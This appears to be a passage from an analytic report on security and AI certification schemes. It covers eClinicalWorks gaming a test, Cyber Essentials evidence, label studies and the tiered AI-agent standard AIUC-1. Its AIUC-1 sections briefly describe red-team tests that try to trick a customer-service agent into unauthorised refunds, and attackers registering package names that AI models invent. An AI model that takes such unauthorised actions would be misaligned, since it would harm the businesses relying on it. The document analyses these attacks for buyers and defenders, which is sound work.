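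This is stronger evidence about certification than EUCLEAK, because the researchers knew exactly which faults were present. But it concerns a cheap automated check, so we can infer little from it about evaluations in which specialists spend months on one product. A shop chooses and pays its scanning company, and a maker of security products pays its laboratory, so both have an incentive to favour a lenient examiner. Common Criteria schemes limit this by appointing outside experts to monitor each evaluation, as the US scheme did for Windows 2000.

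A maker can also tailor a product to the test. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* reported that eClinicalWorks, a large American supplier of health record software, agreed in May 2017 to pay that amount to settle a lawsuit over its certification. Certified software had to look up standard drug codes. The government alleged, according to HealthExec's summary, that the company's software couldn't draw on the complete database of codes, so the company wrote the 16 codes used in the test directly into the software. The government also alleged that the software didn't accurately record what users did.

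In a statement carried by Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*, the company said it had cooperated with the investigation, which it described as centring on technical certification requirements. Because it settled, no court ruled on the allegations. It also accepted a five-year agreement on its future conduct, according to McDermott's *False Claims Act Settlement with eClinicalWorks Raises Questions*.

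The 16 codes show why makers shouldn't know the test items in advance. If the tester had drawn 16 codes at random from thousands, software that supported only half of all the codes would have had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing (½¹⁶). Software that supported 90% would still have passed 19% of the time, so 16 codes are too few to catch minor gaps reliably. With a fixed, public list, software that supported only those 16 codes would pass every time. Makers of health records had already told D'Amore and colleagues that they concentrated on passing the official validator, a milder form of building only for the test.

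These cases can't show how often certificates are wrong, because people hear about failures far more often than about correct certificates. But they do suggest buyers should ask whether the maker could predict the test, and whether anyone other than the certifier has looked at the product since.

### Cyber Essentials

A modest set of checks may still do a lot of good. The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations against common attacks from the internet. Its five basic controls cover firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user accounts and protection against malicious software. For the ordinary certificate, an assessor reviews an organisation's answers to a questionnaire. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's systems. Both certificates cover the same controls, so they differ only in their level of assurance. In the year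 to June 2025, certifiers issued 38,591 ordinary certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates, according to the government.

The scheme also lets an organisation certify only part of itself, under a simple non-interference rule that it must separate that part's network from the rest, for example with a firewall. Buyers still need to check whether the certificate covers the part that will hold their data.

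The best-known evidence for Cyber Essentials is that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on cyber insurance. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which oversees the scheme, attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) gives an earlier figure of 80%. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister's speech from October 2024, cites the 92% as proof that the scheme works.

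The figure doesn't prove that, because organisations choose whether to certify. Just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, or about 0.6%, held a certificate in February 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Those that do certify are probably more careful than average, and might have made fewer claims even without certification.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that careful firms make 1 claim per 1,000 each year, careless firms make 5, and certification has no effect. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only half of uncertified firms are, certified firms would average 1.4 claims per 1,000 and uncertified firms 3. Certified firms would make 53% fewer claims only because a larger share of them are careful.

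With these numbers, certification would still have to cut claims by 83% to bring the total difference up to 92%. Self-selection could explain the whole 92% only if the two kinds of firm differed far more, for instance if careless firms made 20 times as many claims as careful ones, and all certified firms but only a fifth of the others were careful. That seems extreme, so the controls probably do prevent some claims, but we can't tell how many from the insurance figure. Differences between the policies could also matter. The free insurance has a fairly low limit, and a small firm may forget that it has cover.

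Certified organisations also like the scheme. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) reports a survey of them carried out for the government's evaluation. According to CyberSmart, 69% said they had become more competitive, and 80% agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. These are opinions from people who had already paid for a certificate. A more convincing study would follow firms that certified only because a large customer demanded it, and compare their incidents before and after certification with those of similar firms that faced no such demand.

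The UK government sometimes claims more for Cyber Essentials than the scheme's five basic controls can support. The overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, states that the scheme helps protect against "almost all cyber threats". The controls may well stop most of the automated attacks that small firms face, since many of those rely on old software and weak passwords. But they give a buyer much less reason to expect protection from a determined attacker, or from a flaw in software that the certified firm wrote itself.

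## Do buyers trust features that were never certified?

If the online shop is 90% sure that its agent's refund tool is safe, but the evidence justifies only 57%, its false assurance is 33 percentage points. Researchers can find the first number by asking buyers. The second is much harder to find because it depends on how often products with the same certificates turn out to have unsafe features.

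### What a core certificate implies about other features

A certificate for a product's chat feature is some evidence, though weak, that its refund feature is safe, because a vendor that builds one carefully probably builds the other carefully too.

A hypothetical market has 4,000 vendors, half careful and half careless, and buyers can't tell them apart. Careful vendors pass the core test 95% of the time and careless ones 60%. The optional refund tool is safe at 90% of careful vendors and 40% of careless ones. Later, a separate certificate for the refund tool becomes available. Among vendors that passed the core test, 70% of the careful ones and 10% of the careless ones get it.

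| What the buyer knows | Careful vendors | Careless vendors | Safe refund tools | Chance of a safe tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,600 of 4,000 | 65% |
| The vendor passed the core | 1,900 | 1,200 | 2,190 of 3,100 | 71% |
| The vendor passed the core but has no refund certificate | 570 | 1,080 | 945 of 1,650 | 57% |

The core certificate raises the chance by about six points, but the missing refund certificate lowers it by more, because most of the careful vendors have one. A buyer who sees the core certificate and overlooks the missing one would say 71%, which is 13 points too high. A buyer who ignored certificates would say 65%, which is closer to the correct figure.

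The 57% figure is probably too high. It is based on the assumption that, among vendors of the same type, whether a vendor seeks a refund certificate is unrelated to whether its refund tool is safe. But a vendor that suspects a fault has a reason to avoid the test, and a good certifier will reject some of those that apply. If the same number of vendors held refund certificates but every certified tool were safe, only 740 of the 1,650 uncertified tools (45%) would be safe.

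The calculation also assumes that vendors could have had the refund tool certified. If no laboratory offers a refund test yet, all 3,100 vendors lack the certificate and the right answer is 71%. A high price would have a similar effect if it deterred careful and careless vendors equally. So to interpret a missing certificate, a buyer needs to know whether certification was available and roughly what it cost.

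### Do buyers notice a missing certificate?

In economic theory, buyers should be suspicious when a seller doesn't disclose a product's quality. Suppose quality ranges from 1 to 5, with each level equally common, and sellers can either reveal the true number or say nothing. Sellers with a 5 will reveal it. The remaining products then average 2.5, so sellers with a 4 gain by revealing theirs. The same reasoning then applies to sellers with a 3 and a 2, until only those with a 1 have nothing to gain. Buyers who understand this assume that any undisclosed quality is a 1.

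*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game. A sender learned a secret number and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent, and a receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was higher. Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and on average they predicted the receivers' guesses accurately. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback.

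For example, if receivers guessed 3 whenever a sender was silent, senders with a 1 or a 2 would do better by staying silent. The hidden numbers would then average 1.5, half the receivers' guess.

A shop may choose an agent once every few years and discover a refund fault months later, if at all, so it gets little feedback to help it learn from its mistakes. But senders in the game had no innocent reason to stay silent, whereas a vendor may lack a certificate because it is small and the test is expensive. The receivers also knew that the sender was withholding a number, while the shop may not know that a refund certificate exists.

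People seem warier when they can compare a labelled product with an unlabelled one. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked 2,918 UK adults to make imaginary purchases of internet-connected devices, such as security cameras and thermostats. The devices varied in price, functions and whether they carried a security label. Each person saw one of seven labels, and afterwards estimated how likely it was that a device with that label could be hacked.

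| Label | Odds of choosing the device, relative to the same device without a label | Estimated chance that it can be hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Grade A | 3.6 | 43% |
| Grade D | 2.2 | 58% |
| Grade G (the worst) | 0.8 | 63% |
| Seal of approval | 3.1 | 44% |
| List of good features | 5.2 | 51% |
| List of good features, plus a security icon | 5.5 | 49% |
| List of bad features | 2.1 | 55% |

Buyers treated a missing label almost as harshly as the worst grade, and the difference was statistically significant only for security cameras. Even a list of bad features, namely security updates that would end fairly soon and sharing of personal data with third parties, doubled the odds that someone would choose the device. Buyers may have assumed that a device with no label was probably worse, or they may simply have liked labels, but the experiment can't show which.

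AI labels may have a similar effect. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a certification label raised people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. Seeing a labelled system, however, lowered both for an unlabelled one.

In both studies, the label applied to a whole product, and it was easy to see when a product had none. The shop, however, may see one badge at the top of a vendor's website and nothing next to the word "refunds".

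### When a seal is a bad sign

The core certificate in the example is good news only because careful vendors are more likely to have it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the general condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A seal should raise a buyer's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

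A seal is evidence that a seller is trustworthy only if trustworthy sellers are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. This condition fails if untrustworthy sellers are more eager to get a seal and the certifier doesn't stop them.

Edelman tested this on two privacy seals for websites, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. Neither seal restricted how many emails a site could send, what software it offered for download or which sites it linked to. SiteAdvisor, a company that rated websites automatically, checked those things. It gave a fresh email address to each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed downloads on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware. Comparing the seals with SiteAdvisor's ratings therefore shows how well a seal for one kind of behaviour predicts other kinds.

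SiteAdvisor marked 50 of 924 popular sites with the TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, or 5.4%, compared with 2.5% of the more than half a million popular sites without it. An untrustworthy site was therefore more than twice as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal. The relationship also held among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

A certified site could behave badly without lying about its privacy practices. Maxmoolah, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share email addresses. When a tester gave it an address, 485 messages a week arrived from many different senders. A visitor who took the seal as a promise only about privacy policies would have been right, but few people make that distinction when they sign up for a free gift.

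TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Those figures concern TRUSTe's own privacy requirements, so they don't address the complaint about spam and spyware. They are also hard to reconcile with its enforcement record. Edelman reports that TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

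Only 3 of the 287 sites (1%) with the BBBOnLine privacy seal were untrustworthy. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on self-assessment. Edelman concludes that the stricter seal had some positive value. That is plausible, but three sites are very few, and among sites with downloads or sign-up forms the seal's estimated effect was negative, though not statistically significant. His case against TRUSTe is stronger than the one for BBBOnLine. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

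The evidence that visitors trusted the seals was only indirect. Hundreds of companies paid up to $7,999 each year to renew their TRUSTe certification, and any of them could have measured the seal's effect on sales by showing it to only some visitors. If visitors had ignored the seal, most companies would presumably have stopped paying.

A bad seal can survive for years if buyers learn slowly. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, judging by their later behaviour. By January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 members were untrustworthy. Those 1,554 are a broader group than the popular sites in the main comparison. Later members may have benefited from the reputation the first members earned for the seal.

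### Does a seal raise trust in what it doesn't cover?

Psychologists call it the *halo effect* when a good impression of one quality spreads to others. For example, in 2010 Jonathon Schuldt and Norbert Schwarz reported that people judged cookies described as organic to be lower in calories than ordinary ones, although organic rules cover farming and manufacturing methods, not calories.

Johnson and colleagues looked for something similar in security labels and concluded that the labels did not create a false sense of security. People put the chance that even a Grade A device could be hacked at 43%, so they didn't think the devices were immune. But they may still have underestimated the risk. Nobody knows the true chance for these imaginary devices, and if it were 80%, a buyer who said 43% would have false assurance.

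General symbols may also raise confidence. When the researchers added a security icon to the list of good features, people agreed more strongly that the device would protect them from online threats, with the average rising from 4.4 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Such an icon may be justified, but buyers can't tell from the icon alone which threats the device was tested against.

The difficulty is greater for AI, where people may care most about qualities that auditors find hard to measure. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) studied an existing Swiss label with 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. In the study, 302 Swiss adults rated one AI system used in a high-stakes situation, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and another used in a low-stakes one, such as recommending music. They then rated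 both again after learning that each had the label.

Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes situations and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones, and willingness to use the systems also rose. Some of the increase may reflect what participants thought the researchers wanted, because everyone rated each system twice and no comparison group repeated the ratings without a label.

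In 12 separate interviews, people pointed out that the label gave no measure of the AI's accuracy, and some worried that it could therefore lead to "blind trust". Only 2 of the 12 understood "fair user interaction" roughly as intended. In the survey, 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns.

If a label certifies that a medical AI protects patients' data, it is sensible to trust the AI more for that reason, but not to expect more accurate diagnoses unless AIs that protect data well also tend to diagnose well. Scharowski and colleagues asked about trust in the AI as a whole, so their figures combine trust in its data protection with trust in its diagnoses.

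The later experiments by de Almeida and colleagues have the same limit, because their labels also applied to whole systems. They found that labels spelling out the principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain label did, mainly through people's beliefs about the system's competence and reliability. That mechanism could easily produce a halo effect, because a belief that a system is competent isn't limited to the functions an auditor checked. The first experiment's 128 participants were volunteers recruited through social media and direct messages, mostly in Germany, so they weren't typical of people who buy software for companies.

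Buyers may also disagree about who should do the checking. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about AI labels and found mixed preferences between certification by the maker and by a third party. If the agent's vendor put its own declaration about refunds beside an independent certificate for chat, some buyers might give both the same weight.

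None of these AI and security studies tests a product with a certified core and an uncertified module, and existing results suggest opposite predictions. A halo effect would make the shop trust the refund function more because the chat function is certified. De Almeida and colleagues found a contrast between labelled and unlabelled systems, which would make the shop trust the refund function less if it also applies to two functions of one product.

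A fairly inexpensive experiment could answer this question. Researchers could tell buyers how often careful and careless vendors pass each test, as in the example above, and show them an agent with a certificate for chat. One group would see nothing about refunds, and another would see the words "Refunds: not tested, although a test is available". Both groups would estimate the chance that the refund tool is safe. If both knew about the refund test, the warranted answer would be 57% for each group, so the researchers could measure false assurance by comparing the buyers' estimates with that figure.

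### How tiers affect sellers

Vendors decide which tests to take partly by predicting how buyers will read the result. Their choices then change what a badge is worth.

*Label Confusion* (2011), by the economists Rick Harbaugh, John Maxwell and Beatrice Roussillon, models buyers who recognise a label but don't know exactly how strict it is. These buyers judge the label partly by who has it. Suppose a buyer thinks a label is equally likely to be strict or lax, and a vendor with a poor reputation would pass a strict test 10% of the time and a lax one 90% of the time. If that vendor has the label, the buyer should put the chance that the label is strict at 10%. If the vendor instead had a good reputation, and would pass a strict test 80% of the time and a lax one every time, the buyer should put the chance at 44%.

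So an unclear standard is least helpful to little-known or distrusted vendors that have really improved, even though they most need a way to prove it. They may decide not to bother. In the model, additional labels make the confusion worse, and a poorly regarded product can reduce a label's value for other products that carry it. A scheme with several tiers is likely to have this problem if buyers remember the brand but not what "Level 2" requires.

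Adding a lower tier can also raise or lower the amount of testing. Suppose ten vendors can earn a single badge by passing tests for payments, memory and code. Four do and the other six take no tests, so laboratories test 12 functions. The scheme owner then adds a bronze badge for passing any one test, and all six remaining vendors earn it. If the original four keep their badges, the total rises to 18. Each of the four that switches to bronze removes two tests, so the total returns to 12 if three switch and falls to 10 if all four do.

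In *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014), the economists Carolyn Fischer and Thomas Lyon modelled a market where an environmental group and an industry association each offer a label. Even if both labels are perfectly accurate, the environment can be worse off than with the environmental group's label alone, because some firms choose the easier industry label. They later extended their work to labels with several tiers. Whether an extra tier helps depends largely on how many uncertified sellers adopt it and how many sellers drop to it from the top tier.

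Green buildings provide evidence that sellers aim for the thresholds. LEED, an American certification scheme, has mandatory prerequisites and many optional credits, each worth points. Under the 2009 version, a building needed 40 of 110 points to be Certified, 50 for Silver, 60 for Gold and 80 for Platinum. *Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (2014), by Daniel Matisoff, Douglas Noonan and Anna Mazzolini, found that buildings clustered just above the thresholds, with fewer than expected just below.

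A building with 59 points is almost as green as one with 60, but only the second can be advertised as Gold. The clustering therefore suggests that builders value the badge as well as lower energy bills. It also suggests that tiers work to some extent, since Matisoff and colleagues concluded that builders upgraded their designs to reach the next tier. But a building with 60 points gets no better badge until it reaches 80.

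LEED points are also interchangeable once a building has met the prerequisites. In the 2009 version, a builder could make up for a point missed on energy by adding bicycle storage with changing rooms. Two Gold buildings can therefore perform very differently on what a tenant cares about. If an agent scheme added up points this way, a vendor could reach Gold with the options that were cheapest to certify and leave refunds untested. The shop would need the list of points to know whether refunds had been tested.

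### Labels that show what is missing

Car buyers used to face a similar problem with safety equipment that cost extra. Euro NCAP, an independent European programme that tests new cars and awards them up to five stars, introduced a dual rating in 2016. The first rating covers the car with its standard safety equipment. A manufacturer can ask for a second, which covers the car with an optional safety pack.

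The 2017 Kia Rio got three stars with standard equipment and five with an optional safety pack that included automatic emergency braking. Showing both ratings let buyers see how much the pack improved the result. A single five-star rating would have falsely reassured anyone who bought the car without the pack, while a single three-star rating would have hidden the benefit of paying for it.

The same format would suit the shop's agent, although its optional parts mostly add risk. A certifier could rate the agent once with only chat switched on and again with refunds switched on too. Each rating would apply to the whole agent in that configuration, so the second would also catch cases where the refund tool affected chat. If the vendor had paid only for the first test, the label would read "With refunds: not tested".

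Vendors have little reason to print that line voluntarily. In Jin and colleagues' game, senders stayed silent about unfavourable numbers, which made sense given how receivers guessed. But a scheme owner could require the line from anyone who uses the badge. Common Criteria certificates already state their scope, but usually in documents that few buyers will read.

A "not tested" label could also make buyers too suspicious. In the worked example, an uncertified refund tool is still more likely to be safe than unsafe. The label could reduce this problem by distinguishing "not tested", which justifies 57% confidence that the tool is safe, from "no test available yet", which justifies 71%.

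A label with a line for every option might put buyers off. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, asked 500 people to compare smart devices using four label designs. People first expected the more detailed labels to help them most, but after using the labels they moved towards designs that took less effort. In Johnson and colleagues' study, by contrast, 47% thought a label that listed features would help them most in choosing a secure product, 41% preferred grades and 13% preferred the simple seal. Those people had each tried only one label and saw generic versions of the others, so Caven and colleagues' result is probably a better guide to what people will use.

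A sensible compromise would be for the label to name only the untested functions that can do serious harm, such as refunds and code, and link to a page listing the rest. The warning also needs to appear outside the sales brochure, because a shop may buy the agent for chat in January and have someone who has never seen the label switch on refunds in June. A notice beside the switch would reach that person as they decide.

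## How are tiered AI safety certifications built today?

The vendor of the shop's agent can already buy a certificate under AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents with a mandatory core and optional parts. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Makers of customer-service agents use AIUC-1, so it is the closest real counterpart to the invented standard. Agents with quite different optional controls can hold the same certificate, so AIUC-1 also has the problem of the single badge at the top of a website.

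### Counting what AIUC-1 requires

In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system and had asked for comments on how banks should adopt AI. The response includes the requirements and controls from that month's release, which has 51 requirements in force. Each is a short goal, such as "Restrict unsafe tool calls", followed by measures that a vendor "should" or "may" take.

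| Group | Requirements | "Should" measures | "May" measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Security | 10 | 25 | 17 |
| Safety | 12 | 29 | 12 |
| Reliability | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Accountability | 15 | 38 | 18 |
| Society | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 51 | 118 | 66 |

In internet standards, a maker may ignore a SHOULD for a good reason, but in AIUC-1 the "should" measures appear to be the compulsory ones, so readers who know internet standards could misread the wording. The three measures that AIUC describes as supplemental in its submission all come under "may". The text doesn't mark which whole requirements are mandatory. AIUC lists these in an online registry, along with the rules on which requirements apply to which agents.

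The submission gives part of the answer, because it treats five of the 51 requirements as optional:

- flagging high-risk outputs for human review
- monitoring outputs across the categories of risk
- letting users pause, stop or redirect the agent
- running a quality management system
- publishing or keeping documents that describe the system, such as model cards

If vendors can choose freely among these five, the same certificate can cover 2⁵ = 32 different selections, not counting the smaller "may" measures.

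ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, counts 130 controls in AIUC-1, 65 mandatory and 65 optional, "depending on the scope of what the agent does". The total is lower than the 184 measures in the text, probably because AIUC combines related measures into one control. For example, the text has three measures on the outside testing of tool calls, but the submission cites a single control for it. The phrase about scope suggests that some of the 65 optional controls are conditional requirements, which a vendor can't decline once its agent has the relevant capability. A buyer would want to know how many, because a missing control might matter if the vendor declined it but not if it doesn't apply to the agent.

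Some optional measures are important protections. The submission advises that every agent in a bank should have its own traceable identity, and that staff should be able to pause an agent and should test that this works. In AIUC-1, a unique identity for each agent is a "may", and the requirement about pausing is one of the five optional ones. AIUC can reasonably expect more of banks than of every vendor, and the plans for handling failures required under AIUC-1 can include a way to freeze the system. But a bank that followed AIUC's advice couldn't assume that a certified agent met it.

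### The shop's agent goes through certification

Certification starts with scoping, or deciding what the certificate will cover. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. The shop's vendor has only one agent, so it must decide which functions to include. Suppose it submits chat and payments but leaves out the code tool because few of its customers use that tool.

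AIUC next compares the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard, and helps the vendor fix whatever is missing. Then AIUC runs its technical tests. Finally, the auditor carries out a full examination, which may include production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that does this work. Sensiba sends its audit report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Schellman says the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

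AIUC's worked example for the Financial Stability Board, an unauthorised refund, shows how the payment function would be assessed. The vendor would first show that the agent can use only approved tools, that software checks each request before carrying it out, and that the number or value of transactions is limited. It would also provide a record of every tool call. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its job.

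Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control in this example, so the vendor could get its certificate even if no manager ever approves a refund. Manager approval is the protection the shop's committee was considering earlier. The shop might not want it if refunds are capped at £20 each, but probably would if the cap were £2,000.

The testing is extensive, but buyers can easily overestimate what a large number of tests proves. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, put its products through more than 2,000 scenarios. Suppose 200 of the scenarios for the shop's agent concern refunds, and the agent passes them all. After n tests without a failure, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/n with 95% confidence, which here is 3/200, or 1.5%. If 1,000 customers a year try to trick the agent, up to 15 could plausibly succeed. This estimate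 holds only if the tests resemble what customers will try, and a determined fraudster looks for tricks the testers didn't think of.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if technical testing is done at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents. Repeated testing is better than a single test because the model behind an agent can change several times in a year. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

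In June, someone at the shop switches on the code tool. AIUC advises banks to reassess an agent after changes such as new tools, code execution and memory, and it prefers a partial reassessment to a full one if the bank can show which parts the change leaves alone. This is the non-interference condition in other words. But the advice is about a bank's own approvals. Under AIUC-1, the vendor decides which changes need formal approval and tests those before release. The vendor may have done this for the code tool a year ago without ever submitting the tool for certification.

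### Requirements for agents that write code

If the vendor includes the code tool, two requirements in the July 2026 release apply specifically to it. One covers passwords, access keys and other secrets. Under it, a vendor should detect secrets that users paste into the agent, keep them out of the code the agent writes, and securely store any the agent needs to connect to other services. This requirement seems fairly new, because the data and privacy group had seven requirements, all mandatory, when the security newsletter Resilient Cyber described it, and this one is the eighth in the July text.

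The other requirement concerns the security of the code itself. The vendor should steer the agent towards safe ways of querying a database and checking who is logged in. It should also prevent risks from packages, the ready-made software that programs download and build on. AI models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker who notices can publish a malicious one under that name. AIUC suggests checking that each package exists before including it, which rules out names nobody has used but not those an attacker has already registered.

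Both requirements give the vendor a lot of discretion. The second requires safeguards that "promote secure patterns", and one of AIUC's suggestions for the first is an instruction in the agent's prompt. An instruction is easy to add, but the agent may not always follow it, so the shop would want test results. AIUC-1 has six requirements for third-party testing, on adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, invented facts, tool calls and any further risks on the vendor's own list. None of the six mentions insecure code, so testers would be sure to cover it only if the vendor had put it on that list.

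AIUC-1 is firmer on connections to outside tools. It calls for vendors to authenticate whoever calls an agent's interfaces, and gives examples for the Model Context Protocol, which leaves authorisation optional. A certified agent may therefore be better protected here than the protocol requires. However, AIUC-1 makes it optional to monitor for unauthorised changes to a tool's definition after the vendor has approved it.

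The two society requirements, on cyberattacks and on weapons of mass destruction, are the least substantial. In each, the only "should" measure is to supply test results from the company that developed the underlying model. A vendor that builds an agent on someone else's model could meet it with that company's documents, even though the agent has tools that the model didn't have in those tests.

### What certified firms tell buyers

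UiPath announced that certification validates that its agents "operate safely and securely in real-world business environments". Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, used almost the same sentence about its own agents and the work of accounting firms. BSI, another of the scheme's auditors, promises on its sales page, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, to help companies demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for business use. ElevenLabs more carefully writes that the certification shows an agent "has been tested against defined security and reliability risks", which is close to what the evidence supports.

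UiPath's announcement named its document-extraction software, Agents and Autopilot as the products covered, and Fieldguide's named its Field Agents. But neither company listed the versions tested, the number of tests failed or the optional controls it had met. Both gave more prominence to being first. UiPath was the first enterprise automation platform with the certificate, and Fieldguide was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes BlackLine as the first certified "agentic financial operations platform".

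A buyer therefore can't learn from the announcements which optional controls an agent has. It's unclear from AIUC's submission whether the certificate lists them. The submission suggests that a bank's own record of an assessment should include details such as the configuration, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, and any open findings. It would make sense to add the selected options. The shop should ask the vendor for the auditor's report and check each of the five optional requirements. Zeltser adds that a report which covers only "the agent", without naming the tools, model versions and data flows, usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

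AIUC's statements about safety have varied with the audience. In Fieldguide's announcement in May 2026, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". In July he contributed to the submission, in which AIUC wrote that certification normally shows conformity with specified criteria and should not imply a guarantee of safety, and that the bank, not the assessor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. "Safe to deploy" is not a guarantee, but a shop owner who read only the announcement would probably conclude that somebody else had already decided the risk was acceptable.

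### Zeltser's objections

Zeltser's first objection is that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", which lets the vendor decide what counts as one, which one to certify, and which tools, data and setting to include. In July, after he wrote, AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board. Its submission also cites a guide to scoping and describes scope as depending on an agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment. Clearer rules should make it harder to leave out a risky tool unnoticed, though the vendor still decides which product to submit.

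He also objects to vendors choosing their own auditors. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and he writes that promises of a "fast and easy" process have threatened the credibility of SOC 2, an older kind of report on how a service company protects its customers' data. AIUC has one safeguard, which is to watch new auditors at work. Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026, audited the customer-service company Cresta under AIUC's supervision, and became fully accredited in November. A supervised first audit shows that a firm can do the job properly, but it is weaker evidence of how strict the firm will be with later clients.

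Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC both runs the scheme and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. He compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings turned out to be too generous.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would itself lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a good argument in principle, since few certifiers lose money when a product they approved goes wrong, but its strength depends on the amounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that AIUC would earn £30,000 from a borderline vendor, and that certifying its agent creates a 2% chance of a £500,000 insured loss. The expected loss is £10,000, so AIUC would still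 gain £20,000 on average by issuing the certificate. If another insurer carried nine-tenths of the loss, AIUC's expected loss would be only £1,000.

The insurance also doesn't apply to certified agents whose owners don't buy it, or to harm that a policy excludes. But a few public failures would damage AIUC's whole business, which may worry a young company more than any single claim.

According to Schellman, AIUC's staff help the vendor close gaps, and AIUC then tests the same agent and decides whether to certify it. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, but that describes only Schellman's role. International rules forbid accredited certifiers of management systems from advising the companies they certify, so that they don't judge their own advice. AIUC-1 is outside that system because AIUC accredits its own auditors.

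Companies involved in the scheme also have several roles. UiPath helped write AIUC-1 as a "Founding Technical Contributor" before it earned the certificate, and Fieldguide's software supports the auditors who carry out AIUC-1 audits. Standards committees usually include many companies that will have to meet the standard, and their practical knowledge is useful. Their involvement becomes a problem if nobody independent makes the final decision.

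In October 2026, AIUC joined with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The two organisations describe the result as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), it combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, which the AICPA governs.

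The partnership may bring in the ethics rules and disciplinary procedures of a long-established profession. It doesn't obviously resolve the central conflict, because two weeks later Sensiba still described AIUC as the accrediting body. A combined report could also create a new halo effect, because many buyers know and trust the SOC 2 name, even though SOC 2 covers a company's general controls and doesn't test how an agent behaves.

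AIUC has acknowledged to the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and that relying on a few providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". The 80 evaluations that missed the same flaw in Infineon's chips are an example of this. One company runs the technical tests for every AIUC-1 certificate, so all of those tests could miss a kind of attack that the company's scenarios leave out.

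### ISO/IEC 42001 and its statement of applicability

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages AI, has mandatory main clauses and an annex of 38 controls on matters such as data quality and assessing a system's effects on people. The organisation decides which controls it needs and must justify each one it includes or leaves out in a *statement of applicability*. The auditor can challenge a weak justification.

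This rule is better than a free choice because the shop's vendor would have to write down why it left out a control on human oversight, and someone outside the company would read the reason. An AIUC-1 vendor might have excellent reasons for declining human approval of refunds, but the July text doesn't require it to record them.

The buyer sees little of this reasoning, though. LGAI Technological Center (2026), a Spanish certifier, issued an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to the company Qualifyze in August. The scope covers audit management services on a central platform "acording to the statement of appicability V.1" (the spelling is the certifier's). A reader has to ask Qualifyze what the statement contains.

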